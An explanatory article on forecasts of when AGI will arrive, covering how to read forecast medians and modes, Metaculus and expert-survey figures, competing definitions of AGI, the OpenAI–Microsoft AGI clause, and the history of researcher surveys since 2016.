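# Will AGI arrive within a year or two? The arguments, the definitions and the record of forecasts

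## How a forecast of AGI's arrival date works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. In 2026, serious forecasters' predictions for its arrival ranged from 2027 to after 2050.

The late end of the range comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with a proven record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments). In the April and May survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert named 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The early end comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group of professional AI forecasters. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028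 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

Some of that gap is disagreement. Some comes from definitions, since the two groups were forecasting slightly different things, and some from news, since the November forecasters were reacting to a new report on the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic. But much of the confusion about AGI dates arises because people reduce a range of possible years to a single year, then lose track of which year in the range they chose.

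### A spread of dates

A forecaster who has thought about the question spreads probability over many dates instead of picking one. They assign some probability to 2027, some to 2028, and so on, and leave the rest for "much later" and "never". Forecasters call this distribution a timeline.

If the probabilities for each year are added up from the earliest year onward, the date when the total reaches 50% is the median. The forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by then. The lower and upper quartiles are the dates when the total reaches 25% and 75%, and the 80% interval runs from the date it reaches 10% to the date it reaches 90%. The modal year is the single year with the highest probability, though that probability can be quite low.

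The most likely year in a forecast (the mode) can be several years away from the median. Suppose someone gives 20% to AGI arriving in 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and 5% to each year from 2030 to 2040. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, because the running total reaches 50% only at the end of that year. Although this person considers 2027 the most likely year for AGI, they also think there is an 80% chance that it won't arrive that year.

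Most AGI timelines are right-skewed, with a hump near the present and a long tail of later dates, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but has no latest possible date. Each step along the way is similarly lopsided. A research problem that should take a year might take six months if all goes well, but it might also take ten years. A scenario that assumes the most likely duration for every step will therefore tend to finish too early, because the steps that go badly add more time than the steps that go well save.

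### The misreading of *AI 2027*

The best-known confusion of mode and median concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). The scenario describes in detail how AI agents might take over AI research during 2027 and then surpass humans altogether. The year in the title was the authors' modal year, but many readers took it for their median. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2028 when the scenario came out, and his co-author Eli Lifland had 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

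The scenario's year, 2027, was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but his median moved later while they worked. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario for a general audience, explained at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, meaning there is roughly a one in five chance that events go that fast or faster. Lifland put it a little more loosely in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, saying that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

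The technical supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), gave a wide range of dates for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's overall median was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2028, and that of three professional forecasters they consulted was 2033. In all the models behind these numbers, 2027 was still among the most likely years.

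The misreading spread anyway. As late as April 2026, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) counted "one year to go until that prophesied AGI moment". When the forecasters updated their numbers around the turn of the year, several newspapers compared the old modal year with a new figure of a different kind and reported the difference as a delay. The forecasters' medians did move later, Kokotajlo's from 2028 to the end of 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. But a reader who compared Lifland's new median with the year in the title would have counted a delay of about eight years instead of under four.

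The forecasters are partly to blame. They did not add a note about the modal year to the scenario's opening page until November 2025, and the AI Futures Project conceded that it had not reported the old medians very prominently.

A forecast's median alone tells readers little about when AGI might arrive. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this with Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. The forecast peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. The chance of arrival is 28% in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Ord thinks "four years", the distance to the median, is a poor summary because nearly everyone would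 hear it as "between three and five". He says most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the forecast was wrong, though academics may hope they treat it as a median.

### Four years to the median, and still unlikely by the end of 2027

Metaculus, an online platform that pools its members' forecasts, asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. A snapshot from some time between mid-May and October 2026 has about 1,900 forecasters and these pooled figures:

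- 25% by 26 March 2028
- 50% by 8 November 2030
- 75% by October 2036

The end of 2027 falls 86 days before the lower quartile, so the probability that AGI arrives by then must be below 25%. How far below depends on how much probability the forecast places in early 2028, which can be narrowed down from the three dates but not determined exactly.

The 957 days between the lower quartile and the median hold 25 percentage points of probability, or about 0.026 points a day. At that rate, the 86 days from the end of 2027 to the lower quartile in March 2028 account for 2.2 points, which leaves just under 23% for arrival by the end of 2027. The daily rate is higher before the lower quartile, because the first 25 points have to fit into the roughly 500 to 700 days between the snapshot and that date. At that higher rate, the 86 days account for three or four points, which leaves 21% or 22%.

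So the pooled forecast gives a little over a one in five chance of AGI by the end of 2027. That implies both odds of more than three to one against AGI by then and an even chance of it within about four years. The same arithmetic raises the chance to about 32% by the end of 2028, or slightly more if the probability is spread more thinly over later years.

The snapshot predates the November report that influenced Lifland and colleagues, so it cannot reflect how Metaculus members responded to that report. It is also easy to mistake a quartile for a deadline. In an older copy of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the lower quartile was 10 October 2026 and the median was in April 2030. If AGI has not arrived by that October date, that would be only weak evidence against the forecast, because members had given a 75% chance to a later date.

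Other forecasters' quartiles have the same shape on a different scale. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives his own quartiles for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The LEAP experts gave theirs for AGI, assuming it arrives this century.

| Forecaster | Milestone | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus members, between May and October 2026 | First general AI system | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |
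| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027 | 2034 | 2045 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |

In every row, the gap between the median and the upper quartile is longer than the gap between the lower quartile and the median. Labelling a forecaster a moderate because of a late median can also be misleading. Alexander's median is 2034, but he puts the chance of AGI by 2027 at one in four, slightly higher than the Metaculus members do, although their median is more than three years earlier.

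### Who makes the forecasts

Forecasts of AGI's arrival date come from several kinds of people, whose expertise and incentives differ. Researchers who publish at the main AI conferences answer surveys such as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI); they know the technology but are not professional forecasters. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but usually not AI specialists. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Open platforms such as Metaculus take predictions from anyone and, as The Decoder explains, score members on accuracy to encourage them to keep their forecasts up to date. Specialist forecasters, such as the AI Futures Project, build explicit models of AI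 progress and publish their assumptions. Company leaders can see unreleased systems, but they also have products to sell and money to raise. Inc. Russia reported in late November 2026 that one of them, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five types of expert and concludes that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

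### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Many AGI forecasts are conditional, meaning they give the probability of one thing if another is true. People tend to leave out the condition when they repeat the number.

The LEAP figure of 2050 is a good example. The survey had two parts. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. They then gave the year, supposing that this happens. So the 50% chance by 2050 applies only within that 80%, and the plain chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. To reach a plain 50%, the conditional figure has to climb to 62.5%, which happens midway between the 2050 median and the 2065 upper quartile, in the later 2050s. (This is approximate. The 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, and multiplying medians is not strictly legitimate.)

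The early forecasts also have conditions. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, says the team had not made clear whether it was forecasting the actual world or a world in which AI goes at full speed, and that some members had been explicitly assuming the second. Since then the team's forecasts have all been conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. In November, for example, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would likely arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". An SAR is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues call for such a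 slowdown, in the form of an industry-wide pause or at least a slower pace.

To get from such a number to a plain forecast, one has to put the slowdown back in:

P(AGI by 2028) = P(AGI by 2028 | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(AGI by 2028 | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

As a made-up example, say AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by a given date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and the chance of no slowdown is 70%. The overall probability is then (0.7 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.1), or 38%. Two people who agree about the technology can still differ by ten points or more because they disagree about politics. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and notes separately that a pause or an agreed pace would lengthen timelines.

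Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes a conditional forecast, which covers the futures in which nobody slows AI down, from a causal one, which estimates what would happen if someone ruled a slowdown out. Governments are more likely to slow AI down if it is advancing alarmingly fast, so the futures without a slowdown will include many in which it was never very alarming. The chance of AGI by 2028 could therefore be lower in the conditional forecast than in the causal one. The phrase "as fast as is technically feasible" is closer to the causal idea and should not be used for the conditional one.

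### What "unlikely" means in numbers

From here on, "very unlikely" means a probability below one in ten, "unlikely" below one in three, "roughly even" between one in three and two in three, and "likely" above two in three. Other people draw these cut-offs elsewhere. An unlikely event can still deserve a plan. Ord, in his essay for Forethought, illustrates this with a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

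"Within a year or two", counted from December 2026, means by the end of 2027 or the end of 2028. On the Metaculus figures, AGI is unlikely by the end of 2027 and at the upper boundary of "unlikely" by the end of 2028. The median LEAP expert's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039, so AGI is unlikely by either date. Lifland and colleagues give a roughly even chance, 35–65%, that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

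## What AGI means, and how far the date depends on it

Metaculus members, the LEAP panel and the AI Futures Project give dates for different milestones. Some definitions of AGI list tests that a system passes or fails. Others describe work that AI must be able to do, and somebody has to judge whether it can.

### Metaculus's two lists of tests

Metaculus asks about a "weakly general" AI system and, separately, about a "general" one. The weaker tests appear in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an older wording of the question. A single system has to:

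- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, where judges chat with a hidden person and a hidden program and try to tell them apart
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences where only common sense settles it
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
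- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, exploring all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

All four should be easy for a typical college-educated person. The "general" question, the source of the Metaculus dates given earlier, has harder tests that only some people could complete:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to unmask the machine
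- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, given suitable robot hardware and human-readable instructions
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a question-and-answer dataset by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with only one answer per problem counted

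Both questions require a "unified" system rather than a bundle of specialised programs, one that could explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress while building the car. The general question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria, or when the question's author and two AI experts vote that it does.

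Neither list includes holding down a job. A system that could do every desk job would still not meet the general question's criteria if it couldn't build the car.

### Definitions based on work

ESPAI, the survey of AI researchers, asks about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both include physical work and concern what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it.

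The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI for its LEAP panel excludes physical work. The system must be commercially available and outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, so the bar doesn't rise as professionals get better by using AI.

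The question is when more than half the panelists will agree that such a system exists, which could be later than when it first exists. A footnote in the institute's summary also defines the milestone differently, as the first year a commercial system beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. An AI at the 92nd percentile in every occupation would satisfy the main text but not the footnote. The footnote would count an AI that beat everyone at 95% of all work tasks but was hopeless at one whole profession, even though the main text would exclude it.

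The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition does not specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, whether physical work counts, or which humans the systems have to outperform.

The AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones that starts with work inside an AI company. An Automated Coder (AC) is AI that a leading company would keep even if it meant losing all its human software engineers. Next comes the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which a company would prefer even to the best human researchers. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) extends the comparison to other kinds of work. Lifland and colleagues describe it both as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The AC and SAR milestones matter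 to these forecasters mainly because AI that can do AI research would speed up all later progress.

Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI" and avoids "AGI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It would have every tool a remote worker has and be able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Anthropic could run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

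That description is vivid but hard to test. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to pin it down in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. He inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- advance AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as human labour would
- do virtually all the remote research work at any given company in most scientific fields
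- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to cover perhaps a quarter of such work in the United States

Greenblatt would call Anthropic's prediction clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

### Attempts to measure AGI on a scale

A pass-or-fail definition doesn't show how close a system is to AGI, so several groups have proposed scales. Google DeepMind published one in 2023. Its levels run from "emerging" to "superhuman", with separate ratings for narrow and general systems, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

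*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) goes further and gives AI systems a percentage score. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities, each worth 10%, taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built up from decades of mental testing. The paper measures these abilities with human tests adapted for machines, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

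Two OpenAI models got these results, with a maximum of 10 points per ability:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory, storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory, retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
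| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The rise from 27% to 57% is little help in predicting when the score will reach 100%, because memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve at all between the two models. Those three abilities account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. The score could rise quickly if someone solved long-term memory, or stall in the eighties if nobody did.

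*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, because a high score in one ability can hide a zero in another. If GPT-5's other nine abilities all rose to 10, it would score 90% overall while still storing nothing it learned. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give that system zero. This is a good objection to reading 90% as "nearly there", but a weaker objection to the definition, since a system needs full marks in every ability to reach 100%.

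Definitions of AGI also differ in how much they count physical abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains that appear in the psychological literature, including smell, touch and physical coordination. A later framework, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), bases half of its generality score on the average of the cognitive domains and half on a single sensory and motor score, on the ground that human thinking depends heavily on having a body. Purely because of this choice of weights, a system with perfect reasoning and no motor skills would score 0.5 out of 1, though it could count as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

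*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, rates the ten-ability approach more favorably. Psychologists had fixed the list of abilities in advance, so a developer can't pass by picking the ones its model is good at. But the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system could score 100% and still never complete a project on its own, which is what OpenAI's "highly autonomous" and Anthropic's week-long tasks refer to.

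### The best public systems of late 2026 against four definitions

Of these definitions, the Metaculus tests are the easiest to check against the best current systems, such as OpenAI's Astra models. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the four "weakly general" tests as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

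IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes the experiment behind the Turing result. People talked for five minutes with another person and with GPT-4.5, then guessed which was human, and 73% of the time they picked the AI. This is a much easier test than the two hours of hostile questioning in the general question.

| Definition | Requirement | Verdict | Reason |
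|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | Loebner-type Turing test | Probably met | GPT-4.5 beat real people in five-minute chats |
| | Winograd schemas, 90% | Met | On Mollick's count, an old model already passed |
| | SAT mathematics | Undecidable | The score is easy, but outsiders can't check how many SAT papers were in the training data |
| | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Not shown | Outstanding in February 2026 |
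| Metaculus, general | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Not shown | The five-minute result doesn't carry over |
| | Assembling the model car | Not shown | A language model needs a capable robot as well |
| | Question-and-answer dataset | Probably met | The average is easy by now; the minimum in every subject needs checking |
| | APPS problems, 90% | Probably met | Within reach of current coding models, but needs a published score |
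| LEAP | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | Failed | One exception is enough, and even Lifland and colleagues put AI that can do all white-collar work in the future |
| | At most five times the human cost | Undecidable | It applies only to a system that can do the work |
| | Most panelists agree | Failed | The median expert expects this in 2050, if it happens this century |
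| OpenAI charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Undecidable | "Most" and "humans" have no fixed meaning |

Mollick's count also combines results from three different models, whereas Metaculus requires one system that can do everything on the list. A single newer model could probably pass the first three tests, since newer models can do what older ones did. The arrival date of "weakly general AI" may therefore depend on when someone chooses to have a frontier model learn a 1980s video game under the required conditions.

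### The claim that AGI is already here

The case that AGI has arrived rests mostly on the breadth of what current models can do, which someone from 1990 might well have called AGI. Models have passed a version of the Turing test, which people regarded for decades as nearly impossible to pass and as a strong sign of general intelligence. The same models write software, answer questions in medicine and law, and solve mathematical problems, without anyone building a separate program for each.

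OpenAI's leaders have moved towards this view during 2026. Greg Brockman, its co-founder and president, said he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected AGI within a couple of years, and thought it would still be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. In August, its research chief, Mark Chen, put the company about 80% of the way to AGI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, expected to have a system he would consider AGI by the end of the year (Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026)). By September, Brockman was saying that humanity had entered the AGI era, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026).

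Infobae notes that there is no universal scale on which a company could be 80% of the way to AGI. Altman puts particular weight on AI's ability to invent new things, a criterion that isn't in OpenAI's charter.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI has been achieved, but he was using a modest definition. He meant an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which goes viral briefly and then fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. LEAP's definition includes the work of running a company, so by that definition he was conceding that AGI has not arrived.

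The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the whole framing. R&D World quotes him calling language models "deeply flawed imitators" that exploit the Eliza effect, people's tendency to credit a program with human-like abilities because it talks like a person. This seriously weakens the Turing test evidence, because the effect would be strongest in a short chat. It matters much less for definitions based on work. An imitator that could outperform most lawyers, engineers and accountants at nearly all their tasks would meet LEAP's definition however it did so.

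Current systems do not meet the work-based definitions of AGI that most recent forecasts use. People who say AGI is already here and people who expect it in 2050 may agree about everything a current model can do.

### When the definition was worth money

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights under its deal with OpenAI depended on a definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. Microsoft's rights would lapse once AGI arrived, so the two companies needed a way to tell when it had. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the clause's wording over the years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

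The charter's definition was too vague for a contract. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that AGI would mean systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. That definition is measurable, but it measures profit rather than capability. A system could meet it by running a very good advertising business, and a brilliant system might not meet it if OpenAI gave it away.

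In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2025), revenue-sharing payments would stop once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point, or in 2030 if that came first. An early declaration would therefore benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, which is presumably why neither company could be left to decide alone.

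The current agreement, from 27 April 2026, drops all this. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI's announcement (2026) doesn't mention AGI. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports explicitly that there is no longer a panel and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI.

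The day before, Altman had published new company principles, which give AGI less weight than the 2018 charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). But the term still matters in court, where OpenAI's vision of AGI was central to Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, as The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* explains.

### How many years a change of definition is worth

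Comparing forecasts that the same people made at the same time for different milestones shows how much the definition matters. Metaculus comes close to this, since about 1,800 members answered one question and 1,900 the other. In the 2026 snapshot, the Metaculus median was 3 September 2027 for a weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for a general one. Changing the list of tests moved the median by three years and two months. The gap was 18 months at the lower quartile and almost seven years at the upper quartile.

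This is enough to reverse the answer to whether AGI is likely to arrive within a year or two. The chance of a weakly general system by the end of 2027 was about 54%, if the probability is spread evenly between the median and the upper quartile. The chance of a general system by then was a little over 20%.

For the AI Futures Project, choosing a more demanding definition changes the date much less. In November, Lifland and colleagues thought SAR likely in 2027 and gave TED-AI a roughly even chance by the end of the same year. They expect automated researchers to speed up the remaining work so much that TED-AI follows soon after SAR, even though the two milestones look very different. Someone who doubts that speed-up should put many more years between them.

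ESPAI has the largest gap. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. A machine that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the researchers surveyed were reacting to the wording of the question rather than to a real difference in difficulty.

Definitions explain much less of the gap between LEAP's 2050 and the AI Futures Project's dates. The AI Futures Project has the earlier dates even though it sets a higher bar for skill: TED-AI has to beat top experts, while LEAP's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale at a low enough price and that a majority of the panel accept that it qualifies. These requirements might add a few years, but it is hard to see how they could add twenty. Most of the gap is probably a disagreement about how fast AI will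 improve.

### Should forecasters drop the term?

Forecasters could predict narrower milestones instead of AGI. The main advantage is that people would find out sooner who was wrong. Greenblatt, for example, worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. For Anthropic to be right, he reckoned, AI should make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September. It should fully automate their work by December and all AI research by February. Employees of AI companies could check each step fairly easily.

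But a narrow milestone can be easy to check and still be uninformative. Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025. Redwood Research judged that this hadn't happened, but Greenblatt's more basic objection was that the share of lines written by AI has no clear relationship to how much useful work gets done. Anthropic's staff were reporting a speed-up of only 20–40% at a time when AI probably wrote most of the code they committed. Similarly, models passed most of Metaculus's specific tests for "weakly general" AI, but that didn't settle whether AI is general.

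A forecast for one narrow milestone also can't substitute for forecasts of the others. The median LEAP expert put AGI in 2050, but in the same survey the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Someone planning for the job market needs a forecast about most occupations, but someone worried about AI research running out of control needs one about SAR, which could arrive before most office work has changed much.

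Narrower milestones are therefore better for forecasts, provided the forecaster picks one that matters for the decision at hand. AGI is still a convenient name for the subject, but a date for it means little without a test attached. Altman's expectation for the end of 2026 has this problem, because it only requires a system that he would call AGI. If he says it has arrived, nobody else can show that he was wrong.

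## What surveys of researchers and expert panels have said since 2016

People have polled experts about human-level AI since at least 1972, when Donald Michie asked the audience of a lecture series at University College London. Most of them thought it would take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). In 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, began a survey called ESPAI, which it has now run four times with almost identical questions, so the results can be compared.

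### 2016 to 2022: dates that hardly moved

For the first round, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists three ways the survey team tried to estimate when high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task) would arrive. They asked some researchers directly and asked others when machines could take over every occupation. They also asked about recent progress, to extrapolate from it.

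Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combined the curves. Both steps take some judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. ESPAI's headline date is the year in which the combined curve crosses 50%. In the 2016 survey, that year was 2061 for every task and 2138 for every occupation.

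A separate team surveyed AI researchers in late 2019 and got nearly the same answer, an even chance by 2060 of machines that can do "every or almost every" human task. The team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could easily have been due to chance (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

The second ESPAI round, in 2022, had 738 respondents and gave 2059 for every task. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016. The expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the date itself was only two years earlier. The date for every occupation had moved 26 years later, to 2164. Together, the answers to the two questions show no clear movement in either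 direction between 2016 and 2022.

Superforecasters were even more sceptical about the near future. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in AI and other risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how they debated in teams, wrote up their reasons, and had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade each other. On the tournament's AGI question, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. The tournament ended a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

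### 2023 and 2024: two jumps forward

In October 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. It wrote to about 20,000 people, and 2,778, or 15%, took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their combined forecast as a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had moved 12 or 13 years earlier in a little over a year, depending on whether the 2022 figure was 2059 or 2060, since AI Impacts has published both. The forecast for when every occupation could be automated was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, with the 50% date 48 years earlier than in 2022.

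The 10% figure for 2027 is ESPAI's closest answer to whether AGI will arrive within a year or two. A 10% chance of arrival by then is on the edge of "very unlikely", but the milestone includes all physical work, so it is harder to meet than most definitions of AGI.

Some of the jump might come from inviting a wider pool of researchers. AI Impacts found that this pool gave similar answers about the risk of human extinction, which is weak evidence that the change made little difference, but the pool's views on dates could still differ. The more obvious explanation is that the researchers had spent a year watching ChatGPT and its successors.

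AI Impacts conducted the fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The date for every task was another five years earlier, at 2042, and the date for every occupation was 18 years earlier, at 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

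These are the newest ESPAI figures, but the researchers answered two years ago, before they had seen the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

| Survey | When people answered | Respondents | Even chance of human-level AI | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | Late 2019 | AI researchers | 2060 | Not asked |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
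| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June–October 2022 | Superforecasters, among 169 participants | After 2050 (20.5% by 2050) | – |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |
| LEAP, wave 8 | 20 April–11 May 2026 | Experts | 2050, if before 2100 | – |
| LEAP, wave 8 | 20 April–11 May 2026 | Superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 | – |

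The trend in ESPAI forecasts may not continue, because opinion has no reason to move at a constant speed. The every-task date moved 17 years between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, and another two years at that pace would bring it to the late 2020s. But the same extrapolation in 2022, based on the 2016 and 2022 rounds, would have missed the jump that came a year later.

In a survey for a March 2025 panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question contained no date, though people often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far away. A respondent who thinks AGI needs a new idea may expect that idea next year or in 2060. The result is evidence about how AGI might be built, and it bears on the date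 only if new ideas are slow to arrive.

### Half a century between two wordings

In every ESPAI round, respondents have given much later dates for the automation of every occupation than for machines that can do every task. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 105 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

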